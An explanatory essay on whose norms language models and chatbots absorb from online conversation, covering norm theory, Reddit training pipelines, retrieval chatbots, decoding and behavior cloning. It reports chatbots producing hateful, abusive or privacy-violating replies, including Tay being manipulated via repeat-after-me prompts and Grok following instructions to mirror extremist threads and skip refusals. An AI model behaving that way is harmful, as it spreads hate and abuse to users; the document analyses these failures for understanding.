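# Whose values a language model learns from online conversation

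## Norms, imitation and the path from a post to a reply

A language model is a computer program that produces text by estimating which words are likely to come next. Developers derive those estimates from a corpus, the collection of text on which they train the model, which often includes public conversation from forums and comment sections. People there exchange information, but they also tease, scold, console and ignore one another, and a model that learns to continue their conversations picks up patterns in this behavior. Its replies therefore reflect somebody's norms, and whose norms they are depends on many separate choices by the people who write online, the platforms and the engineers.

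### Values and norms

A value is a lasting preference about what matters. The psychologist Schwartz (2022) describes values as beliefs tied to feelings, which refer to desirable goals and serve as standards. Values also hold across situations, whereas norms usually concern particular actions or settings. For example, someone who values kindness everywhere may follow one norm about condolences at work and another among old friends.

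A norm is a shared expectation about behavior, but the word has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) distinguished descriptive norms, which are what most people do, from injunctive norms, which are what most people approve or disapprove of. Descriptive norms influence people by offering evidence about what is sensible (if everyone does it, it probably works), while injunctive norms influence them through the prospect of reward or punishment from others.

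Driving shows how what people do can differ from what they expect others to approve of. *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026) reports a survey of 2,699 licensed American drivers. In the previous 30 days, 48% had driven 15 mph over the limit on a freeway, and 91% thought that other drivers in their neighborhood drove too fast on freeways at least sometimes. Yet 83% believed that the people important to them would disapprove of going 15 mph over. These are drivers' own reports, and speeding drew less disapproval than any other risky behavior in the survey, but the gap is wide. A system would learn to speed from recordings of freeway traffic, but would learn to object to speeding from what drivers expect their families to say about it.

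Cialdini and colleagues showed that the descriptive norm can influence people even where the injunctive norm is strong. They watched 139 visitors to a hospital return to their cars in a parking garage and find a handbill under the windshield wiper. The researchers had either cleaned the garage floor or covered it with litter. In the littered garage 41% of visitors dropped the handbill, compared with 11% in the clean one. When a member of the research team first dropped a handbill in view of the visitor, which drew attention to the floor, the figures were 54% and 6%. A later replication, summarized in FORRT's *Social Norms*, again found that the state of the surroundings affected littering. But it went against the original study's prediction that a single piece of litter in a clean place would make people litter less. The main effect therefore looks better supported than the theory of attention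 built around it.

Online threads contain both kinds of norm. Replies show what people do when someone posts bad news or a bad argument, while votes, moderators' decisions and replies that scold other replies show what people approve of. Votes and removals affect a system that learns only from the text of replies indirectly, by changing which text survives.

Norms also differ between groups that share a language and a website. *SCENE* (2026), a test of whether models can infer a chat group's unstated rules, opens with a group of college friends who prefer a joke to open sympathy when one of them shares bad news. A newcomer who always offered comfort would seem awkward there. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) calls such norms implicit, because the community has no standard wording for them, and gives the example of how close to stand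 to a conversation partner. Laws and proverbs are explicit norms. A system can learn an implicit norm by imitation without anyone stating it, which is useful but makes it hard to list afterwards what the system has learned.

When researchers speak of a model's values, they mean something less demanding than Schwartz does, a pattern in what the model writes that need not involve feelings or goals. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) treats a value as the position that underlies a model's answers to questions calling for judgment, such as whether a country should stop immigration. The evidence for a value is the model's stances. A stance is the position that one text or reply takes on a question, which can be support, neutral or oppose. The model's value on a topic is a vector of the three stances' average probabilities across many questions and sampled answers. If 60% of the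 answers on a topic support it, 30% are neutral and 10% oppose it, the value is roughly (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

### How a conversation becomes training data

Each training example pairs a message with the reply someone gave to it. The model receives the message, and training adjusts the model to make the recorded reply a more likely output. After millions of these examples, the model tends to answer as the people in the corpus did.

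Henderson, Budzianowski and colleagues (2019), in *A Repository of Conversational Datasets*, published scripts that convert comments from Reddit, an American discussion site divided into topical forums called subreddits, into pairs of context and response. Each Reddit comment is attached to the post or comment it answers. The scripts take a comment as the response and the chain of comments above it as the context. In one example, two people exchange greetings, one asks about the weather, and the recorded response is that it doesn't feel like February. From 3.7 billion comments written between 2015 and 2018, they obtained 727 million examples, about one for every five comments.

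Much of the loss comes from rules that look purely technical. The scripts discard an example if the response or the message just before it has more than 128 characters or fewer than 9, or if the site has replaced either text with its marker for a deleted or removed comment. The 128-character limit keeps quips and drops nearly all careful advice, though nobody chose it for that purpose.

Other developers split the same threads differently. For *DialoGPT*, a Microsoft model trained on Reddit, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) turned every path from the top of a thread to one of its last replies into a separate training example, 147 million in all. A comment that set off fifty branches of argument can therefore enter the corpus fifty times, compared with once for a comment that nobody answered.

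Reddit still licenses its text for training language models. CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025) put its license with Google at $60 million a year, and Fortune (2024) reported an agreement that lets OpenAI train on Reddit content. Access for everyone else is narrowing. The company will close its older public data interface in March 2027, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026).

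### Choosing a stored reply or composing a new one

*From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) describes two ways a system can use message–reply pairs. A retrieval-based chatbot stores the pairs in an index, much as a search engine stores web pages. When a user writes a message, the program finds similar stored messages, ranks the replies people gave to them and sends the best one. Microsoft's XiaoIce, released in China in 2014, is the best-known chatbot in this tradition. A person wrote every sentence that such a program retrieves, even if they were answering someone else about something slightly different.

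A generative model stores no list of replies to choose from. It composes a reply word by word from learned probabilities. For a message S and a reply made of the words w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

p(reply | S) = p(w₁ | S) × p(w₂ | S, w₁) × p(w₃ | S, w₁, w₂) × …

Training raises the probability the model assigns to the replies in the corpus. The finished model spreads probability over a vast range of replies, including many that nobody wrote, and a single output can draw on the habits of thousands of people. An examiner can, at least in principle, trace an offensive answer from a retrieval-based chatbot to the person who first wrote it, but a generative model provides no such record.

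### Pretraining and post-training

Nearly all current systems are generative, and developers train them in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous corpus, of which conversation is only one part. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) calls the result a base model, the usual name for a model before any training as an assistant. Developers then begin post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on chosen examples of instructions and good answers. In preference optimization, they show it pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and adjust it toward the preferred kind.

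The boundary is less clear than these definitions suggest. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually full account of current practice. The largest model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, covering web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and several languages. The team generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the pretraining data, some of which imitates the instruction-and-answer format of fine-tuning. A middle stage of 1.9 trillion tokens then adds more instruction following before post-training begins. A base model built this way has been trained on a great deal of assistant-like prose, so the way it replies does not come only from people online.

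Post-training also bears on the difference between what people do and what they approve of. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions at predicting 10,050 human decisions in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In single-round games the advantage reversed, and the post-trained models won about four comparisons for each one they lost. The researchers suggest that post-training pulls a model toward behavior people endorse, whereas players in a long game bluff and retaliate. This fits the two kinds of norm only loosely, because the post-trained models' predictions in the single-round games were closer to game-theoretic solutions, which are not the same as conduct that other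 people approve of.

### Eight steps from an opinion to a reply

Between a person's opinion and a model's reply lie at least eight steps.

1. Who writes. A person who holds an opinion and never posts it leaves nothing to copy. A person who posts forty times a day leaves forty comments.
2. Who replies. The system imitates answers, so its norms come from those who chose to answer. A post about a speeding ticket may attract mostly people who like joking about speeding tickets.
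3. What readers upvote. Votes affect which comments other people see and respond to, and a developer can also use them to select text. They record approval, but only that of the people who vote.
4. What moderators and engineers remove. Moderation removes or demotes posts on the platform itself; filtering removes text from the corpus later. Henderson and colleagues inherited the platform's removals when they discarded comments marked as removed. Zhang and colleagues added their own, with a blocklist of offensive phrases and the exclusion of many whole subreddits.
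5. Which language. Zhang and colleagues also dropped any reply that lacked all of the 50 most frequent English words. Whatever Reddit's users approved or mocked in Portuguese mostly went with it.
6. How the system copies replies. Retrieval returns one person's sentence, while a generative model blends many. The formal name for training a system to do what recorded people did in the same situation is behavior cloning, and the people are its demonstrators.
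7. How the system chooses one reply. The rule for turning probabilities into a reply is called decoding. A program may take the likeliest reply or draw one at random in proportion to its probability. Zhang and colleagues tried another rule: they drew 16 candidates and kept the one from which a second model could best guess the original message, which penalizes bland answers that would fit anything.
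8. What later training changes. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the same base models on two popular sets of example answers. On immigration, one set made the models more neutral and the other made them more supportive.

Each step can shift the norms, so "the average of online conversation" can mean several things. Suppose a forum has 100 members and someone asks whether it is fine to drive 15 mph over the limit on an empty freeway. Eighty members think it is not, but only 10 of them comment, once each. Of the 20 who think it is fine, 15 comment, 5 of them three times and the rest once. Disapproval is then the position of 80% of members, 40% of commenters and 29% of comments. If a generative model learned the comments perfectly and drew its replies at random, 29% of its replies would express disapproval. If it always gave the most likely stance, none would. If all 100 members voted according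 to their opinions and the developer kept only comments with more upvotes than downvotes, this would remove every comment in favor of speeding, and the same training method would produce a model whose replies always express disapproval. Fine-tuning on neutral answers could then produce a model whose replies take no side.

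## Chatbots that reuse what people wrote

The simplest way to imitate online conversation is to store what people wrote and send it again. Retrieval-based chatbots do this, so each reply carries the norms of one person's comment. Developers still strongly influence those norms, because they choose which comments to store and which of several plausible ones to send.

### How retrieval works

Social media made this kind of chatbot practical, because sites such as Twitter held millions of messages along with their replies. *Data-driven response generation in social media* (Ritter and colleagues, 2011) used Twitter conversations to compare two methods. The main program treated replying as translation, turning the phrases of a post into the phrases of a reply, while the other retrieved an existing reply. Human judges preferred the translated replies to the retrieved ones, and in 15% of cases preferred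 them to the reply a real person had given. But a program that assembles its reply from fragments may not produce a proper sentence, as Ji, Lu and Li (2014) pointed out in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Short Text Conversation*. Retrieval avoids this problem and lets developers inspect the possible replies in advance, which helped products such as Google's Smart Reply for email.

Ji and colleagues built their system from posts and comments on Weibo, a Chinese microblog service similar to Twitter. For each new message, quick comparisons pull a small set of candidate pairs out of the index. Slower models then score each candidate in several ways, and a ranking model combines the scores into one:

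score(q, (p, r)) = ω₁Φ₁ + ω₂Φ₂ + ω₃Φ₃ + …

Here q is the new message, p is a stored post and r is a comment someone wrote under that post. Each Φ is a matching score, and each ω is its weight in the ranking model. The program sends the comment with the highest total. In the experiments, the top comment was a suitable reply 64% of the time.

Suitable replies to the same post can follow quite different norms. In one of the paper's examples, a Weibo user writes about watching the sunset in Hawaii with a big glass of wine. One person says to enjoy it and share photos, another asks to come along next time, and a third says to stop showing off because everyone else is still coding in the lab. All three are ordinary replies, but the first is warm and the last teases a colleague.

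Suppose a chatbot has stored the warm comment and the tease, and a new user writes that they are finally on the beach. The program scores each comment on how similar the new message is to the stored post (weight 0.6) and how well the comment fits the new message (weight 0.4). Both comments belong to the same post, so both get 0.8 for similarity. If the warm comment gets 0.5 for fit and the tease gets 0.3, the totals are 0.68 and 0.60, and the program sends the warm one. If the user adds "while you lot are at work", the tease may fit better. A fit of 0.6 would raise its total to 0.72, and the program would send the tease instead.

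Neither score measures whether people would approve of the reply or records that the tease came from a colleague. A chatbot that retrieves a comment reuses it outside the relationship in which someone wrote it, and a joke that is friendly between colleagues may be rude from a stranger. In another comment under the Hawaii post, someone asks when the traveler's talk will be, which makes sense only to people who know that the trip is for a conference.

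### XiaoIce

Microsoft's XiaoIce had attracted 660 million users by July 2018. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works in enough detail to follow the norms through each stage.

XiaoIce's designers began by choosing its personality. They collected the conversations of millions of people and labeled each person "desired" or not, based on whether their conversations contained things like swearing and bullying. Most of the desired people were young women, so for the Chinese messaging service WeChat, the designers made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl who is always reliable, sympathetic and affectionate, with a wonderful sense of humor. They designed other personas for other regions. The labels could identify people who seldom swore or bullied, but they weren't evidence that users would rather hear from a teenage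 girl, or that a kind reply from a middle-aged man is worth less.

The message–reply pairs came from social networks, public forums, bulletin boards and comments on news articles. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, estimated the topic, emotion and opinion in each pair. When the writer's profile was available, the system added details such as age and gender. Microsoft then kept only the pairs whose reply was empathetic and fit the persona. It also removed pairs with inappropriate content, personal information or spelling mistakes.

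This filter probably did more than the choice of websites to set XiaoIce's norms. A rude forum and a polite one could supply similar replies, since the filter would block most of the rudeness. In the terms of Cialdini and colleagues, the forums supplied descriptive norms, and the filter admitted only replies that met the designers' injunctive norm for how such a girl should speak. Even the spelling rule favors people who write carefully.

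For each message, the program retrieved up to 400 candidate replies from this database. It could add up to 400 similarly filtered sentences from public lectures and news quotations. From August 2017, a neural network trained on the same pairs could also compose up to 20 new replies. Stored human sentences were still much better than the network's replies. In a pilot study, judges gave the top rating to 22% of replies from retrieval alone, 6% from the network alone and 32% from the two together.

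A ranking program scored all the candidates, and XiaoIce sent one at random from those above a threshold. The ranker had learned from examples that people labeled from 0 to 2, according to how well the reply suited the persona and whether it was likely to keep the conversation going. Zhou and colleagues give these examples, translated from Chinese:

| User's message | Labeled 0 | Labeled 1 | Labeled 2 |
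|---|---|---|---|
| I have a pain in my stomach. | Exercise is good for your health. | Have you been drinking hot water? | Come and talk to me, just distract yourself. |
| I feel so stupid. | The elephant has a high IQ. | Learn more and improve yourself. | That is what lots of smart people say about themselves. |
| I did not pass the exam. | It depends on whom you compare against. | Don't worry, try it next time. | At least you don't have to wonder if you can pass. |

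The practical or plainly encouraging replies get a 1, and the jokes and invitations to keep chatting get a 2. Three examples cannot show how the ranker behaved in general, but they are consistent with Microsoft's goal for the whole system. The company mainly measured success by the average number of conversation turns per session, which rose from 5 in 2014 to 23 in 2016, compared with 9 for conversations between people in its own study. Zhou and colleagues defend the measure by noting that they averaged it over months, so a chatbot could not do well by prolonging one conversation with bland questions and driving the user away. That is a fair answer to the charge of gaming, but the measure still favors long conversations. The people on the forums did not necessarily share that preference, just as a friend might well tell someone with a stomach ache to stop chatting and see a doctor.

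After XiaoIce launched, Microsoft also began adding its conversations with users to the database, and these came to more than 30 billion pairs by May 2018. By then, 70% of XiaoIce's replies came from its own past conversations. When XiaoIce answered a message with a sentence from an old forum, that sentence could enter the database again and be reused to answer other messages. A person may still have written the sentence, but the number of copies now reflected how often the ranker had picked it, as well as how often people had said such things.

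A small calculation shows how this could shift the norms. Suppose that half of the replies people originally wrote are witty and half are practical, and that the ranker is 1.5 times as likely to pick any given witty reply as any given practical one. In the first round, 60% of the chatbot's replies are witty, and the share stays at 60% if the database never changes. Now suppose that in each later round 70% of the stored replies come from the chatbot's previous round and 30% from the original web text. The witty share rises to 67%, then 71%, and levels off near 77%. With no web text, it would approach 100%. The 70% is borrowed loosely from XiaoIce, and the other assumptions are hypothetical. Repetition can amplify a mild preference in the ranker, and text from outside the loop limits this effect without removing it.

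### Tay and SimSimi

Microsoft explained in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that XiaoIce's reception in China had led it to wonder whether a similar chatbot would succeed in a very different culture. It built Tay for Americans aged 18 to 24 and released it on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Tay soon posted racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets. The company had planned filters and tested Tay with varied groups of users. It blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability.

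The evidence supports only part of the common account that Tay learned hatred from the internet. Many of its offensive tweets came from users who told it to repeat after them, and a program can do that without learning anything. But Tay wrote others without being told what to say. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, for instance, Tay answered that it was made up. Microsoft's apology did not identify the vulnerability, so it is hard to say how much of the behavior came from learning and how much from repetition.

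Tay reflected the norms of the people who went out of their way to write to it, many of them to make it say something vile, rather than those of Twitter's users as a whole. A chatbot that adapts to its users in public is influenced most by whoever makes the most effort, and a group with a plan can easily put in more effort than people who are just chatting.

Some commentators contrasted Tay with XiaoIce, and Santa Clara University's *a tale of two chatbots* notes that parts of the press called the Chinese chatbot "nicer" or "kinder". Microsoft had filtered XiaoIce's stored replies to fit an affectionate persona, and it drew them from websites in a country that censors online speech. We therefore can't tell from the contrast how much of the difference came from the two chatbots' users and how much came from the filters.

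SimSimi, a South Korean chatbot from 2002, gives replies written by its users. When it has no answer to a message, it asks the user for one and adds it to a shared database. *Chatbots' Empathetic Conversations and Responses*, a study of how chatbots answer people in low moods, reports that SimSimi has more than 115 million conversation pairs and over 400 million users, in 111 languages. Users can teach it the answer they think is correct or the one they would like to hear. *User-Chatbot Conversations During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that SimSimi uses text similarity and conversational context to choose a stored answer when replying to someone else.

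Thai authorities banned SimSimi in 2012 after users taught it to swear and to criticize leading politicians. In April 2018 its developer suspended it in Brazil, where it was popular with children, after accusations that it had sent sexual messages, bullying messages and death threats. The developer conceded that the app had done significant social harm there.

People who teach SimSimi a reply aren't saying it to anyone. Someone who insults another person on a forum may get an angry answer, a downvote or a ban, but someone who teaches SimSimi an insult never meets the person who receives it, and may only be testing whether it works. The database is therefore poor evidence of how people talk to each other, because they wrote the replies with no one there to object. The two cases also differ in how widely people would object. Most would disapprove of a death threat to a child, but many Thai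 users may have approved of criticizing politicians.

### Private chats and political answers

The South Korean company Scatter Lab used private conversations for Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, which it released in December 2020. Private conversations might seem a better source than public ones, which can attract trolls and pranksters. Users of another Scatter Lab app, which analyzed couples' relationships, had uploaded their private chats from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service. South Korea's privacy regulator later found that Lee Luda selected its replies from about 100 million sentences that women in their twenties had written in such chats.

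Lee Luda soon made hostile remarks about lesbians and people with disabilities, and some of its replies appeared to contain real people's names and addresses. Scatter Lab withdrew it in January 2021, and the regulator fined the company that April. The women whose sentences it used had written them to a partner and had no reason to expect that a stranger would receive them. That is a failure of consent. The private setting also affects the norms in the chatbot's replies, because people say things to a partner, some tender and some prejudiced, that they would not say in public. A retrieval-based chatbot sends both kinds to strangers.

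In China, someone other than a reply's author or recipient may object to it. In the summer of 2017, the internet company Tencent removed two chatbots, BabyQ and XiaoBing (the transliterated Chinese name of Microsoft's XiaoIce), from its messaging service QQ. BabyQ had answered no when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. XiaoBing had told a user that its "China dream", a slogan of President Xi Jinping, was to go to America. That reply sounds like a joke somebody once made online, though its source is unknown. Neither answer was abusive, and many users probably found them funny, but both broke a norm that the state enforces regardless of what users think. State control also affects which Chinese text exists for chatbots to copy.

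When Reuters later tried BabyQ on its developer's own website, the chatbot responded to the question about the party by suggesting a change of subject. XiaoIce also declined to discuss political topics such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Zhou and colleagues describe a mechanism that could produce such refusals. If a message contains improper content, or if the system fails to find a good reply, XiaoIce sends a prepared one, such as a suggestion to talk about something else. A change of subject may therefore mean that the developers have blocked a topic, or only that nobody on the forums ever said anything suitable about it. To help tell which, an examiner can ask about equally obscure subjects that are not sensitive and see whether the chatbot avoids those as often.

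### Grok's replies to posts on X

Generative models can also repeat what users have just written. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, answers people on X (formerly Twitter) when they mention it in a thread. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", as Engadget reported in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The episode lasted 16 hours, according to *Grok's Meltdown* (Ticong, 2025).

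xAI attributed it to an update that contained outdated code and made Grok susceptible to the posts of X users, including extremist ones. The company also published a more technical explanation, which the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. xAI's staff had experimented with Grok's instructions, partly through ablation, which means taking out one part at a time to see what changes. They traced the behavior to three passages. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and to keep things engaging.

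According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values when that seemed necessary for an engaging answer, and to reinforce any leanings users had already shown, including hate speech earlier in the same thread. Grok followed the preceding posts when it should have refused users' unsavory requests. This required no new training, because Grok's input included both the thread and instructions to match it.

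PolitiFact reported that Musk blamed users more directly, saying that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. xAI's own experiments suggest that users were only partly responsible. The hatred came from them, but xAI had instructed Grok to copy their tone and to be unafraid of giving offense. Although xAI was investigating its own product, it identified specific lines that it had written, which makes its account more credible than a vague reference to manipulation would be. Outsiders would need the same version of Grok to repeat the tests.

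The companies behind Grok and XiaoIce both wanted conversations to be engaging. XiaoIce had a persona filter that restricted what it could say in pursuit of that goal, whereas Grok was instructed to adopt the tone of whoever was present. In a thread of extremists, the reply that best continues the conversation is likely to be extreme.

### Which comments Reddit's AI search selects

Retrieval is again common as the first stage of AI search, and a generative model then writes the final text. Reddit Answers, launched in December 2024, responds to a question by finding posts and comments across Reddit and combining them into one answer with quotations. Such a system can favor some people's norms over others' even if nobody attacks it.

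Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, tested Reddit Answers with 10,000 questions based on real posts in 20 subreddits that offer advice or support on subjects such as money, health, law and marriage. They submitted each question three times and collected the threads used in the answers, which contained 14.68 million comments. They could then compare the comments that Reddit Answers used with unused comments in the same thread.

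A typical answer combined material from about seven subreddits. Only around one in six of the retrieved posts came from the subreddit where someone first asked the question. For questions from the smaller communities, about two-thirds of the posts came from larger ones. Subreddits have different norms, so the source of an answer matters. Someone who asks a small British mental health forum for advice may want to hear from people who know the local health service and the forum's way of talking about illness. The researchers also measured similarity in meaning on a sample of 589 questions. For 79% of them, the post the question came from was closer to it than any retrieved post, so better matches elsewhere don't fully explain the mixing.

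Within a thread, Reddit Answers mostly used comments that readers had voted up. The typical selected comment scored higher than 91% of the comments in its thread, while the typical unselected comment scored higher than 45%. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.53% of those selected. Early comments, which have more time to collect votes, were also more likely to be selected. Reddit Answers almost never used moderators' official comments. These often explain a community's rules, so the system may leave out some of the few comments that state a community's norms explicitly.

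Selection also varied with a comment's style. The odds of selection are the chance that a comment was selected divided by the chance that it was passed over. A comment one standard deviation more formal than average had 49% higher odds, and one equally far above average in directives such as "should" and "must" had 7% higher odds. The odds were 21% lower for comments that described personal experience, 20% lower for those with positive emotion and 8% lower for those with social warmth.

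Votes explain some of this, because Reddit's users also tend to upvote formal comments and give fewer votes to personal ones. The researchers estimate that votes, position in the thread and timing account for about half of the advantage of formal comments and over a third of the disadvantage of personal ones. The rest comes from how Reddit Answers selects comments. Users gave somewhat more votes to toxic comments, but Reddit Answers was less likely to pick a toxic comment than an equally visible civil one.

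These are correlations, and a formal comment may sometimes be chosen because it answers the question better. Goyal and colleagues checked this by looking only at comments that replied directly to the post, and by estimating how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to explain the correlations. Their main findings on votes, formality and personal experience held up, but several smaller ones did not.

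The generative model then changes the selected comments further. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the text in the comments that Reddit Answers quoted, but 0.06% of the text in its answers. They made up 0.9% of the text when OpenAI's GPT-5 answered the same questions with a web search. On an advice forum, people often help a stranger by describing what happened when they faced the same problem and letting the stranger judge. Reddit Answers is less likely to select such a comment, and when it does, it tends to turn one person's story into general advice.

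## What kind of average imitation training learns

A generative model learns roughly the average of what people write online, but that average can either preserve their disagreements or blend them together. Which one happens depends on how developers train the model and how a program then picks one reply from the model's probabilities.

### Behavior cloning

Engineers used behavior cloning to teach robots and self-driving cars long before they applied the term to chatbots. In its vocabulary, the situation is a state s, the response is an action a, and a policy π is a rule that gives every action a probability in every state. For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the reply. Training looks for the policy that makes the recorded replies most probable overall:

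π̂ = the policy π that maximizes Σ log π(a | s)

The sum runs over every recorded pair of message and reply. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its words, so the logarithm of the reply's probability is the sum of the logarithms of the word probabilities. Training a language model to predict each next word is therefore a special case of behavior cloning, as Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*.

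Suppose a corpus contains ten replies to the same message, seven that offer comfort and three that make a joke. Under this objective, a policy that offers comfort with probability p and jokes otherwise scores 7 log p + 3 log(1 − p). With natural logarithms, the score is −6.93 when p is 0.5, −6.11 when p is 0.7 and −7.65 when p is 0.9. The score is highest when p is 0.7, the share of comforting replies in the corpus. A policy that never joked would score minus infinity, because that is the logarithm of zero. Training thus pushes a model to reproduce the proportions in the corpus, including the less common replies.

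The formula doesn't require the demonstrators to be experts, so if the corpus is a forum, the "expert" is whoever posted there. The usual descriptions of the method make it sound more selective. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), a textbook, notes that behavior cloning assumes an expert who acts optimally. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) allows for any number of demonstrators but calls them collectively "the expert".

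### How much each person counts

With many demonstrators, the ideal result is a mixture of their policies:

π(a | s) = Σ wᵢ(s) πᵢ(a | s)

Here πᵢ(a | s) is the probability that person i would give reply a in situation s, and wᵢ(s) is the share of the corpus's examples of s that come from person i. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) derives the version in which everyone has equal weight. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets the weights vary with the situation, which is more realistic for a forum.

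Suppose Ana and Ben are the only people who answer posts about losing a job. Ana has written nine replies, all practical, and Ben has written one consoling reply. An ideal imitator gives practical advice 90% of the time. If only Ben answers posts about bereavement, and he always consoles, the imitator always consoles the bereaved. It has mostly Ana's norms about work but only Ben's about grief, so its behavior across both subjects matches neither person's.

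The weights are counts of training examples, so they also depend on how developers prepare the corpus. DialoGPT's way of splitting threads, for instance, gave extra weight to people whose comments set off long arguments. Anything in the conversation that hints at who is speaking also changes the weights.

A real model only approximates this mixture, and it may approximate some parts better than others. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey, 2025) studies robots that must learn several behaviors, each for a different set of situations. It shows that the training loss is the sum of the robot's mismatches with each behavior, weighted by that behavior's share of the data. If one behavior supplies 95% of the examples and another 5%, a given mismatch on the common one adds 19 times as much to the loss. A model that cannot fit everything will therefore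 tend to fit the common behavior. If it learns from a forum with thousands of arguments about sport and a few dozen replies to people in mourning, it is more likely to get the norms of mourning wrong than those of arguing about sport. Developers can give rare examples more weight, but they then have to decide how much each behavior should count.

A model sometimes cannot learn how often people give each answer. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) proves this with an artificial case in which every question has two correct answers. A system can then answer perfectly without training, but no amount of data lets it match how often a demonstrator picks each answer on questions the demonstrator never faced. A developer who only wants acceptable replies therefore has an easier task than one who wants to accurately reproduce how a community's answers divide.

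### A forum of 100 members

Suppose the members of another 100-person forum, like the one that discussed speeding, disagree about whether it is all right to look through a partner's phone. Seventy disapprove and write one comment each. Thirty approve and write five each, perhaps because they keep coming back to defend themselves. Those who approve have then written 150 of the forum's 220 comments.

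An ideal imitator that draws its replies at random approves 68% of the time, like the comments. Most programs let developers adjust this with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_T(a) = p(a)^(1/T) / Σ p(b)^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favor options that were already likely. At 0.5, the program squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a reply is treated as a single choice between approval at 68% and disapproval at 32%, the squares are about 0.46 and 0.10, so approval rises to 82%. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always takes the likeliest option, which developers call greedy decoding.

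| Way of counting | Share that approves |
|---|---|
| Members | 30% |
| Comments | 68% |
| Replies at temperature 1 | 68% |
| Replies at temperature 0.5 | 82% |
| Likeliest reply | 100% |

A view that 30% of members hold becomes the model's only answer. The unequal number of comments raises its share from 30% to 68%, and greedy decoding raises it from 68% to 100%. A developer who knew who wrote each comment could divide its weight by the number of comments that person wrote. Sampled replies would then approve 30% of the time, and the most likely reply would always disapprove. Greedy decoding is also sensitive to small changes in the corpus. If each approving member had written two comments instead of five, there would have been 60 approving comments and 70 disapproving ones, and the model's only answer would have switched to disapproval.

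Training on squared error would give another kind of average. Developers often use this objective when the output is a number, such as a steering angle. It penalizes each prediction by the square of its distance from the recorded value, and the prediction with the lowest total penalty is the mean. If half of the recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a model that predicts the mean steers straight into it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) treats this averaging of distinct strategies as a separate problem from errors that build up over time. On the forum, a program trained this way, with disapproval scored as 0 and approval as 100, would learn to predict 68, a lukewarm approval that none of the members feels. A language model trained on log-probability instead learns a probability for each view, so each reply it samples expresses a view that some member holds.

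The calculation for the forum is simplified. Real programs apply temperature to each word in turn, so the result also depends on how people phrase their views. Suppose all 70 disapproving comments begin with "No", while the 150 approving ones begin with "Yes", "Sure", "Fine", "Absolutely" or "Why", with 30 comments for each word. Greedy decoding starts with "No" and goes on to disapprove, although most comments approve. At a temperature of 0.5, approval falls to 48% instead of rising to 82%. Low temperatures favor views that people express in stock phrases over views that they put in their own words. To find out which stance a model favors, an examiner should therefore sample many replies and sort them by stance, since the most likely reply can be misleading.

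Real models seem to favor the most likely answer even more than the ideal imitator does. *Speak vs. Know* (2026), which examines language models as substitutes for opinion surveys, cites earlier findings that their answer probabilities concentrate too heavily on one or two options. The models come closer to the spread of human opinion when they state in words how a group's answers would divide. So a model can have fairly good information about a disagreement and still answer as though there were none. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), two models gave nearly the same answer every time to several survey questions at low temperatures. Higher temperatures largely solved this but affected how often the models gave invalid answers, so the researchers chose 0.9 as a compromise.

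### Smart Reply and dull answers

Google found a problem with suggesting the most likely reply while building Smart Reply, a feature launched in 2015 that suggests three short answers to an email. An early prototype tended to suggest "I love you" in response to seemingly anything, according to Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015). Miklós (2015), a Gmail engineer who announced the feature in a post of the same name, recalled that the phrase was a common suggestion when Google's staff tested the feature at work.

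The prototype was doing what Google had trained it to do. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes a training objective that is the same summed log-probability as in behavior cloning, and the program then looked for the likeliest reply. "Thanks", "Sounds good" and "I love you" are all very common in email, so they were safe guesses whenever the model was unsure. The mixture formula suggests why the result was so inappropriate. If an email gives few clues about how the two people know each other, the model gives probability to replies that couples would send as well as those that colleagues would. A specific answer is also less likely to be chosen because its probability is split among many phrasings. In a sample of 10 million short replies, Kannan and colleagues found that more than 40% occurred only once, whereas people nearly always write "I love you" the same way.

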